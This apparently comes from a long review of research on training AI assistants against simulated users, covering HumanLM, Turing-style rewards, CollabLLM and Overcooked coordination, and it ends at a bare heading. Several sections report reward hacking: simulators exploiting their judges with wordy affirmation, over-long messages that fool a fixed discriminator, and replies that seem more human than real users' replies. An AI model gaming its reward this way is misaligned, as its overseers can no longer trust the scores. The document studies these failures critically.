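During training, the model sometimes writes a full reply and sometimes only describes the user's state under one heading, such as "disappointed and unwilling to argue." A language-model judge compares several attempts with what the real person wrote and scores each from 0 to 1. The aim is to minimize the number of states the simulated reply misses plus the number it wrongly adds. Suppose Ruth's "Fine" expresses disappointment and a wish to drop the subject. A simulated "Whatever" might match both and have no errors. "Good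 point, thank you!" is an equally plausible sentence, but it would have four errors because it misses both states and adds agreement and gratitude.

HumanLM's training data came from 26,000 people, who wrote news comments, book reviews, political responses, emails, messages to assistants and Reddit comments on personal problems. Its replies scored 13.2 out of 100 on average for agreement with the real ones, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative method. The improvement was largest for book reviews, at 36%, but only 8% for personal problems and 4% for conversations with assistants, the two areas closest to relational training.

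In a further test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and rated how similar three simulated versions were to it. HumanLM's version was the most similar in 41% of cases, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two. This evidence comes directly from the people being simulated, but they were commenting on a stranger's life and nobody had provoked them. The states are also guesses that the judge inferred from the text, and a one-word reply like Ruth's provides little evidence for them.

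### Affirmation that fools the judge

A simulator can exploit the judge that scores its replies, a problem that also affects trained assistants. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line in everyday dialogues. A judge rewarded predictions that matched the real line's meaning and included all of its information. The reward rose throughout training, but the replies became long and full of needless affirmation. The judge rewarded wordiness because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include whatever the person said.

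The researchers also measured the log-probability that each model gave the real lines, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Training | Log-probability of the real line | How often people preferred the model's line to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with written reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
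| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the real line | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Letting the model reason before replying made the judge-based training worse, apparently because it helped the model find what the judge liked. The last method in the table also uses reasoning, but without a judge. It increases

E[log p(y | x, z)]

where x is the conversation so far, z is the model's reasoning and y is the line the person really wrote. Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes that line more probable. In one dialogue, a mother answers her sick child, and this model had her promise to stay home. The model trained by plain imitation had her suggest that the child go to the doctor, which sounds natural until one remembers who is talking.

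The researchers used the small model they were training as the judge, and a stronger judge might have been harder to fool. Needless affirmation would make an already cooperative simulated user even easier to please.

### Passing as a particular person

A person could answer the same message in many ways, so rewarding agreement with one recorded answer penalizes others that would have been just as realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a version of the Turing test instead. The judge reads some of a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies, one real and one simulated. It then rates from 1 to 7 how likely it is that the simulated reply is the real one. The reward is

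r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

where s is the rating. A rating of 4, meaning that the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and anything from 5 upward earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap because the simulator had begun to produce replies that seemed more human than the real ones. They also penalized replies that were much longer or shorter than what the person had written.

They trained simulators on PRISM and on Reddit discussions, after a first round of imitation. Then 360 people read pairs of replies and chose the one they thought was real. These are the shares of choices that went to the simulated reply:

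| Training | Conversations with assistants | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

In conversations with assistants, a perfect simulator would score 50%, because readers could only guess which replies came from real users. The imitation-only model was already at 50%, yet Wang and colleagues treat 57% as the best result. At 57%, the simulated replies fit readers' idea of a user better than real users' replies did, which is the problem the cap was meant to prevent. The improvement on Reddit, from 41% to 50%, is more convincing.

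Readers in this test may have missed differences between the real and simulated replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same kind of pairs, identified the real reply at least as often as people did in most comparisons. The test also covers only single replies that follow a real conversation, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would remain convincing over ten turns of its own, which training an assistant requires.

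### Retraining the detector

Whole conversations are the subject of Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts with imitation of WildChat users and then trains on the reward

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats its instructions or itself word for word, or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator conveys. Termination rewards the simulator for leaving the conversation once it has conveyed them and penalizes it for leaving earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator, a small model trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones, classifies the messages as more likely to be from a real person.

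With a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, which made it less like a user. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, mixed with older ones so that it would still detect exploits it had seen before.

They compared the two approaches using three detectors and counted a conversation as natural if it fooled at least one. With the retrained discriminator, 71.8% of conversations passed, compared with 11.3% with the fixed one and 42.0% with no naturalness reward. Two versions that used a language model to judge naturalness also did worse than having no naturalness reward, at 14.0% and 24.5%.

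Even the retrained version may have improved less than this suggests. One of the three detectors was trained specifically to recognize the simulator under test. It gave the simulator's conversations an average 25.3% probability of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards, so the simulator had become easier for this detector to recognize. An assistant that trains with the simulator for thousands of episodes has a similar opportunity to learn the simulator's patterns.

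### Criticism in words

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Ditto on written criticism as well as scores, since a low score alone doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. A judge scores and criticizes the model's first attempt, and the model tries again with access to the criticism. Training uses GRPO to compare the first and second attempts as one group. If the second attempts score better, the model learns to produce such answers without the criticism.

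On ten tasks that included predicting characters' decisions, playing users and playing SOTOPIA, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726. Ordinary GRPO with the same data reached 0.678, about three-quarters of the gain, without the written criticism. The criticism did help with keeping secrets in SOTOPIA, which training on a single combined score tends to neglect.

For most tasks, GPT-5-nano gave the feedback and judged the result. No person wrote any of the criticism, and the advice doesn't always concern realism. In one SOTOPIA episode, the model played a seller who wanted at least $17.30 from a buyer called Samuel. It was criticized for telling Samuel not to waste its time, and later advised to acknowledge his integrity and reduce friction. This is sound advice for a seller, but some real sellers are rude, and simulated users are already too polite. A judge with the same standards might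 teach a simulated Ruth to control her temper. To make her more lifelike, the feedback would have to address whether someone in her position would have sent that message. The judge can only know this from records of how people behave.

### Calibration to another model

The aim of all this is a better partner for training assistants. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* does this in two stages. It first fine-tunes a simulator on users' messages, then freezes it and trains an assistant in conversation with it. Like Dann and colleagues, the paper derives a limit on how far a simulator's errors can distort the expected total reward, but its version weights each error by when it occurs:

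R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ

Here H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ is the simulator's error at turn i, counting from 0. In a seven-turn conversation, an error in the first turn counts seven times as much as one in the last. This weighting assumes a reward at every turn. The paper's experiments give a reward only at the end, so each error would count once.

The experiments compared three ways of training a small assistant to help edit documents and solve mathematics problems:

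| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed records of past conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

BLEU measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version. The fall from 32.2 to 26.1 suggests that training with an unsuitable simulated user can make an assistant worse.

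The paper presents calibration as alignment with human behavior, but Qwen3-235B, a large general model instructed to act like a user, played every user in the calibration data. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The results therefore show that an assistant does better with Qwen3-235B after training with an imitation of it, but not that calibration makes an assistant more useful to people.

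### Natural but off task

These favorable results seem to conflict with the customer-service comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in which none of four specialized simulators did better than the best general model. Tests by Gul and colleagues help explain this. They gave each simulator the same 2,000 aims, taken from WildChat, and counted a conversation as valid if it was natural, ended properly, passed the quality check and conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements:

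| Simulator | Requirements conveyed | Conversations judged natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 58.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The general models stayed on task but sounded like assistants, while UserLM-8B, the original UserLM, sounded like a person but strayed from the task. It conveyed 88% of the requirements when there was only one but 47% when there were seven, compared with 97% and 78% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A customer-service task can involve names, dates, an order number and several wishes, and a simulated customer who forgets half of them makes the agent fail. Such a customer could therefore score badly in that comparison even if it wrote exactly like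 a person.

The training data must also suit the task. HumanLM-Opinion was trained on Reddit comments, and half of its messages here conveyed none of the user's requirements. Yet it was nearly the best match for real users on coding in the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, which measured only how users behaved, not what they discussed.

UserLM-2.0 suggests that developers don't have to choose between the two qualities. Real users conveyed 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users conveyed 70% to 77%. UserLM-2.0 followed the human pattern more closely than the other simulators, but it still used 59 words per requirement, compared with 34 for people. However, it had trained on this kind of task with the same assistant it faced in the test, and nobody has reported how well it would simulate a customer.

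A simulated Ruth has to keep wanting the assistant's approval, and keep the details about her husband and the $18,000 consistent, throughout an argument in which she may say very little. That requires both staying on task and sounding natural, and none of these tests includes such a conversation.

### Few quarrels in the data

The largest collection used here, WildChat, records people using a chatbot, mostly to get something done. To train UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues used only its non-toxic part and removed conversations with only one user message. These and other filters left about 199,000 of 3.2 million conversations. These choices are sensible for simulating long tasks, but they may remove many of the users that relational training needs most, such as those who became abusive or left after one bad answer.

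Other collections contain more personal material, but from a less useful point of view. The Reddit threads in HumanLM are about family conflicts and life decisions, but the simulator is trained to write the comments, so it learns how bystanders judge a quarrel, which may differ from how the people in it behave. HumanLM also includes emails between employees of the energy company Enron, who had real working relationships but wrote mostly about business. Some of Ditto's tasks draw on novels, which contain many quarrels and reconciliations, but novelists invented these for readers.

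Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a dataset of about 13,000 conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday life. The speakers include mothers, friends and colleagues, but the dataset gives them no shared past, and each conversation lasts only seven or eight turns. Even a simulator trained on a perfect record of human friendships might misrepresent how people talk to an AI. A user can close an app without saying goodbye, but leaving a friend that way would be an insult. Users may also tell an AI things they would hide from a friend, or forgive it more easily because they don't think it meant any harm.

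PRISM comes closer in one respect, because it includes several conversations between each person and AI models. Wang and colleagues could therefore give their simulator a user's history. But several conversations by one person aren't a relationship with one assistant, in which trust could grow or break down. None of the datasets used to train these simulators records a person and an assistant quarrelling and then repairing the relationship.

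Collecting such data raises difficult questions about consent. The people who wrote replies for the HumanLM study had to agree explicitly that their text could appear in a public dataset. The researchers also told them to leave out identifying details and to write only about public knowledge or fictional situations. These rules protect the participants but prevent them from writing about their own marriages, for example. For the public posts and emails, the safeguard Wu and colleagues describe is removing identifying information. This protects intimate conversations less well, because the events described may reveal who is speaking.

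The risk continues after training. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator trained to pass as a particular person could help someone impersonate them, and suggest marking generated text and developing better detectors. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator fine-tuned on user data may reproduce private information, and suggest privacy-aware training or synthetic data. Synthetic conversations would protect people's privacy, but they would again depend on what a model assumes about quarrels. A user's consent also can't cover everyone discussed in a conversation. If Ruth agreed to share hers, she would also expose her husband's savings and her classmate's unpaid loans without their consent.

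## Tests with real people after training in simulation

The most direct way to evaluate a simulator is to let people use an assistant trained with it. Suh and colleagues did this with assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. An earlier project on collaborative writing seems to contradict their main result, but experiments with a cooperative video game had produced a similar result several years earlier.

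### The same assistant, different simulated users

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The basic role-player makes up everything the user writes.
- The role-player with real openings starts with a real user's first message and makes up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, and often gets a temperament drawn at random, such as impatience or careless typing.
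- The learned simulator, which they fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, starts with a real message too.

They then used each simulator to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant. Each copy held roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and the same two judges rated how helpful the copy had been.

The researchers recruited 283 participants online and assigned each of them a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it so they had some idea of what they wanted. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once and saw both replies side by side. They picked one and explained their choice, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

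A win rate counts each tie as half a win:

(W + T / 2) / n

where W is the number of wins, T the number of ties and n the number of choices. At 50%, people have no overall preference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
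| Learned simulator, against basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people did not detectably prefer the result to the untrained assistant, though the interval includes a gain of up to five points. People chose the assistant trained with the learned simulator about seven times in twelve, whether the alternative was the untrained assistant or the one trained with the basic role-player. Participants often described it as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found it too long. They said the assistant trained with the basic role-player wrote thorough drafts, but they often called it stiff.

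### How much of the gain comes from realistic users

People tried only the assistant trained with the basic role-player, not those trained with the two better ones. The basic role-player makes up the opening message as well as the later ones, whereas the learned simulator starts from a real opening message. Some of the 57.3% could therefore come from practice with real opening messages.

A benchmark called WildBench allows a rough estimate. It contains 1,024 real conversations, each cut off before the assistant's last reply. The assistant writes that reply, and three language models that played no part in the training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. These are the shares of requirements that each assistant met:

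| Assistant's training partner | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-player and the learned simulator. The remaining 4.9 points are substantial, but the learned simulator's lead in the study with people might have been smaller against a better role-player. WildBench may also favor the learned simulator, since both draw on WildChat. The study with people doesn't have this bias.

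The writing tasks may favor the learned simulator for another reason. On WildBench, training with it instead of the basic role-player improved results most in creative writing (by 12.9 points), role-playing and editing, and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks depend more on accommodating what the user wants. If so, the benefit might also be large in conversations like Ruth's, but none of their tasks involved comforting or disagreeing with someone, or repairing a quarrel.

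The assistants were also very small by the standards of 2026. The researchers repeated the WildBench comparison with an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, and got the same ranking. This makes it less likely that the ranking was an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model a hundred times larger. Such a model might already handle curt or confusing users well and so gain less from the training.

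### Swapping the simulated users

A test with hundreds of people is too expensive to repeat after every change to a simulator. A cheaper option is cross-simulator evaluation, in which each assistant talks to simulators it didn't train with. In the table below, each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with, and each row is the simulator used in the test. Scores run from 0 to 100.

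| Test partner | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

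Only scores in the same row are comparable, because a cooperative partner raises every assistant's score. In the first row, the four trained assistants score almost the same, so a developer who tested only with the basic role-player would see no reason to prefer one. In the fourth row, the assistant trained with the basic role-player falls almost ten points behind, and its gain over the untrained assistant shrinks from 20.0 points to 12.0. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gains at least 20 points with every partner, including the role-players not used in its training.

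In the fourth row, this assistant is tested with the same simulator it trained with, which may explain why it does best there. Testing with the second learned simulator partly addresses this concern. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned that simulator on a later collection of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants, and removed any overlap with the first collection. The assistant's lead is even larger with this simulator, at six points over the next best. But both learned simulators follow the same recipe and draw on users of the same service, so they may share errors.

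The same assistant ranks best in the table and in the study of people, but the table is less reliable for measuring how much an assistant has improved. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gains 12 points with the learned simulator, although people noticed no improvement. The scores appear to come from the judges used in training, so some of those points may reflect the judges' preferences. A developer could use such a table to reject an assistant that does well only with the partner it trained with, but the table may not predict what people will think.

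### Later turns

Suh and colleagues also examined whether the difference between assistants grows as conversations get longer. They calculated

Δₜ = L(t) − P(t)

where L(t) is the average score of the assistant trained with the learned simulator in conversations of t turns, and P(t) is the same for the assistant trained with the role-player with real openings.

With that role-player as the test partner, Δₜ hardly changed. With the learned simulator, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with the role-player fell faster. A role-player's follow-up messages are tidy and cooperative, so an assistant trained on them gets little practice with vague or confusing ones. A poor answer to one vague or confusing message can lead to another that is just as unfamiliar. The earlier bound on a simulator's error grows with the number of messages because errors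 accumulate in this way.

A weakness of this comparison is that it compares short conversations with long ones instead of following the same conversations over time. Some may have run long because the simulated user was hard to satisfy, and the stronger assistant would have a larger lead in those regardless of length. In the study with people, every participant continued for at least five turns, and the advantage of training with the learned simulator again tended to grow. But this trend is only suggestive, because with around 90 choices per turn, each win rate has a margin of error of about ten points.

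### Why larger simulators helped in one case

Making the simulator larger improved the assistant more when the simulator was learned than when it role-played with personas. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned learned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and trained an assistant with each. The assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the WildBench requirements, respectively. With the role-playing simulator, the assistant met 57.7% using the original model, 57.5% using a newer 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% using a 32-billion-parameter one.

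They attribute this to the two kinds of simulator using extra capacity differently. A larger learned simulator predicts people's messages better, with perplexity on held-out conversations falling from 4.85 for the smallest to 4.01 for the largest. A larger role-player may write more fluently, but it still has no human data to match.

The explanation is reasonable, but the contrast in the data is less sharp than the paper implies by claiming that larger role-players give no gain. The assistant trained with the larger of the two newer role-players won 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points) against the assistant trained with the smaller one, which is just distinguishable from chance. Increasing the learned simulators from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but increasing them to 32 billion did, with a win rate of 56.8%. So larger role-players may help a little, and larger learned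 simulators help more. No people used these additional assistants.

### Doing without a simulator

A developer who has enough human conversations to train a simulator could also use them to train the assistant directly. Suh and colleagues tried this. They cut recorded conversations at each user message, had the assistant write only the next reply, and had the usual judges rate it.

On WildBench, this assistant won 57% to 63% of comparisons with the three assistants trained with role-players, and was level with the one trained with the learned simulator (49.3%). WildBench tests the next reply in a recorded conversation, which is what this assistant was trained to produce. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

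Simulation with a role-player was therefore worse than no simulation, at least on this benchmark, and simulation with a learned user was modestly better. The advantage might be larger for behavior missing from the records, such as staying candid when a user is angry.

### CollabLLM and its role-played user

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) reported in *CollabLLM* that an assistant trained with a role-played user worked better for real people. They wanted assistants to ask what the user needs instead of guessing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, and GPT-4o-mini played users who wanted help with a document, a program or a mathematics problem.

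Their reward for a whole conversation was

R = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The first term compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The second penalizes long exchanges, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was. To score a single reply, the researchers simulated possible continuations of the conversation, each a few turns long, and averaged R across them.

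Simulating later turns can show the benefit of asking questions before answering. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another asks which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge that was given only the immediate replies rated the first more helpful. Simulating the next few turns reversed the ranking, because the answers to the questions led to code that worked.

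Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The assistants were CollabLLM, the untrained Llama model, and the same untrained model with an instruction to ask questions. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. This 17.6-point difference matches the paper's headline figure for higher satisfaction. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than users of the instructed one. Participants criticized the instructed model for repeating its questions, and one user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

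If the three groups were about the same size, each had around 67 people, and the 17.6-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Reasons for the disagreement

The two studies look similar in many ways. Suh and colleagues took the instructions for their role-player from CollabLLM, followed its procedure for the human study and used the same three kinds of document. The instructions and the writing tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why one role-played user helped and the other didn't. Several other things differed:

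| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Model playing the user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Training tasks | Documents, code and mathematics | Varied requests from WildChat |
| Reward | Task result, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
| What people judged | The document and the session as a whole | Two replies at each turn |
| Compared with | The untrained model, with and without an instruction to ask questions | The untrained model and one trained with another simulator |

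The reward is the most likely explanation. CollabLLM's reward favored engaging the user and keeping the exchange short, and people evidently liked both. A model could learn these habits even from a simulated user who reacted unrealistically, because part of the reward came from a reference document and part from the length of the exchange. Suh and colleagues used a general rating of helpfulness, which depends more on what the simulated user says. In CollabLLM's simulated tests of document editing, the largest change was in interactivity, which the reward explicitly included. Its rating doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, while the document's similarity to the reference rose only from 32.2 to 36.8.

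How people judged the assistant could also matter. A question can annoy people when it appears and still lead to a better document. Participants who rated the document at the end could credit the assistant for this, but participants who chose between two replies at every turn might have preferred the reply that already contained a draft.

The difference in assistants is harder to assess. An eight-billion-parameter model may have learned things that a three-billion-parameter model couldn't, or the untrained Llama model may have been a weaker baseline. GPT-4o-mini may also have been a better role-player than the Qwen model, but this explanation is less likely because larger role-players gave only a small benefit.

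CollabLLM compared its assistant only with two untrained baselines, so it shows that the simulator, reward and training helped in combination, but not how much the simulator contributed. A learned simulator might have helped more. Neither study separated the effect of the reward from that of the simulator, which would require training assistants with every combination of the two rewards and the two kinds of simulated user, then testing all of them with people.

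CollabLLM's habit of asking for clarification did carry over to a new task, in which some of the questions it was given were ambiguous and others were clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the untrained model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The measure d′, used earlier to compare users at fault with those who weren't, rose from about 0.32 to 0.66. The model therefore became better at telling when clarification was needed, but also more likely to ask for it when it wasn't. Both changes would matter for a friend or counselor, since someone in distress may find an unnecessary question intrusive.

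### Cooperative games with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) had already found that agents can work well with a simulated partner and badly with people. It used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both earn the same reward. To do well, they have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

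Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that cooperation is different because an agent that expects perfect play from a teammate chooses a plan that depends on it. If the teammate makes a mistake, the agent may get 1 point when it expected 8. In a competitive game, the agent benefits from an opponent's mistake. In one of their examples, it gets 7 points when it expected 3.

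The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained within a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model of human play. They had about 16 recorded games between people for each of five kitchens. They fitted the human model to half of these games and used the other half to build a second human model for testing.

Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more with its human partners than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The self-play agents tended to stick to one route around the kitchen and kept colliding with people who went the other way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent trained with the human model used both, but the self-play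 agents used only one and stood waiting for soup while the person filled the other.

The difference was smaller with people than with the second human model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the human model couldn't do. So a simulated partner can also make an agent look worse than it would with people. Such adaptation is useful in a cooking game but may not be good for a friendship. If Ruth learned never to mention her husband because the assistant handled the subject badly, their conversations would go more smoothly but help her less.

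An inaccurate human model could also hurt an agent's performance. An agent that planned its moves with one human model but played with a second, slightly different one got stuck in loops and did much worse than an agent that planned with the right model.

### Humanlike partners or varied ones

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Training with the human model may have helped because it behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, whether or not it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but a later experiment made it more plausible.

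Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

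In this study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in several ways. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or an agent trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the other three.

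When Strouse and colleagues left out the unskilled partners and trained an agent only with the 32 finished ones, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner acting at random. Human players often stand still, which finished self-play agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with experts is unprepared for human players. The same may be true of a language model trained only with articulate, cooperative users.

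The experiment doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Its human model was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of them for training, compared with about 16 in the earlier study. More data might have produced a stronger competing agent. Participants also preferred the agent trained with the human model to the population-trained one, even though their teams' deliveries didn't differ significantly, so people apparently notice things about a partner that the score doesn't measure.

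Training partners can differ in habits and skill but still all want the same thing. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player preferred tomatoes to onions, but a Fictitious Co-Play agent ruined the player's tomato soup by adding onions. The paper argues that training partners should also have different preferences, including ones that earn fewer points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, and tested it with 25 people. In one kitchen, the agent scored higher with them than people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

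The same uncertainty applies to Suh and colleagues' learned simulator. It is closer to real users than a role-player is, but it probably also exposes the assistant to a much wider range of messages. When a few personas were added to the role-player, the share of WildBench requirements that the assistant met rose by only about one point. This is weak evidence against variety as the explanation, because four or five temperaments offer far less variety than 269,000 conversations.

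### Comfort, counseling and conflict

The studies above tested writing and cooking. The closest test of relational behavior is in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), which trained a counseling agent on regenerated versions of dialogues instead of live conversations with a simulated user. Fifteen people talked to each of several anonymous agents three times, for up to 15 turns each time. They rated how natural, comforting and helpful each agent was, and the study measured how much their negative emotion decreased during the conversation.

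The trained agent achieved a larger decrease than all the alternatives, and its clearest advantage was in helpfulness. It was the only one that tried to recommend things the person could do. In RLVER, by contrast, training on a simulated user's mood left advice rare. The results suggest that training on generated dialogues can teach support that people find useful. But only 15 people took part, and they picked a problem such as depression or a job crisis from an existing dataset, so they may not have had the problem themselves. The study also didn't measure their emotions after the conversation ended.

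*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) trained agents on conversations that a language model had imagined. The tasks required the agents to ask questions or build rapport so that they could adapt to the user. Twelve people took part in the evaluation. To examine difficult users, the researchers showed participants finished conversations and asked them to rate the agents. This reveals less than live conversations would about how people respond when they are in a difficult exchange themselves.

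Neither study tested how an agent handles a quarrel, a negotiation or a user who wants bad advice. The SOTOPIA projects did train models to bargain and settle disagreements, but people only read those models' conversations. A live test for Ruth's situation would need a different design from the one that worked for blog posts. If she were shown two replies side by side, she would probably pick the one that approves of the food truck, and the conversation would continue from that reply. By the fifth turn, the candid assistant would be responding to a conversation shaped by the other assistant's replies, and its win rate would be low even with real participants. The researchers would have to let each assistant hold its own conversation with her, then measure outcomes such as whether she asked to see the truck's accounts or told her husband, rather than which reply she liked.

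## Long relationships in simulation and among real users

Most of the people who tested assistants trained in simulation used them only once. It takes many conversations to see whether an assistant keeps a promise or gradually becomes someone's only confidant. Two projects have given simulated characters a shared history, and several experiments have followed real people who used chatbots for days or weeks.

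### Forty episodes with the same partner

Two friends in SOTOPIA meet for a single episode, with no earlier interactions to draw on. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) chained 40 episodes between the same two characters. They kept SOTOPIA's characters and had GPT-4 write more scenarios, for a total of 41 per relationship type, then drew each pair's scenarios at random from those that suited their relationship. Some episodes affect later ones. For example, if one character asks another to donate to a series of charities, the other may refuse a request after having already given.

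GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters. Each character's memory was either the complete record of all earlier episodes or a summary of 200 to 300 words for each one. The summaries covered what happened, any useful negotiating tactics, and what the character had learned about the other. By the last episode, a character's summaries totaled about 8,000 to 12,000 words.

GPT-4 judged goal completion and believability. In late episodes it overlooked obvious failures, so the researchers gave it a checklist of eight items, such as not repeating sentences, not confusing oneself with the other character, and not opening with something from an earlier episode. The believability score became

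B = max(b − 5k, 0)

where b is the judge's initial score and k is the number of items the character failed. A character with an initial score of 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two.

Because the penalty is so large, the judge's mistakes can greatly affect the score. A human annotator checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on each item and disagreed with 72 of the 400 failures GPT-4 had reported, or 18%. A constant error rate would lower believability throughout without making it decline over time, but the error rate could also rise as the history gets longer.

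When given the complete record, all three models became less believable and less successful as the episodes went on, and GPT-4o declined most. The models mixed up their current goals with old ones and sometimes made remarks unrelated to the conversation. When given summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores, and Llama 3.1 declined much less. People who played the same episodes with a language model as their partner scored well throughout.

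Goel and Zhu interpret the decline as a severe lack of social intelligence. But summaries largely fixed it, so a simpler explanation is that these 2024 models couldn't pick out what mattered in a very long text. The risk for training is a simulated partner that loses track of the relationship. A simulated Ruth might ask for approval of the food truck months after giving up the idea, and the trained model would be practicing with a partner that doesn't remember their quarrel.

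### Remembering a friend in order to persuade her

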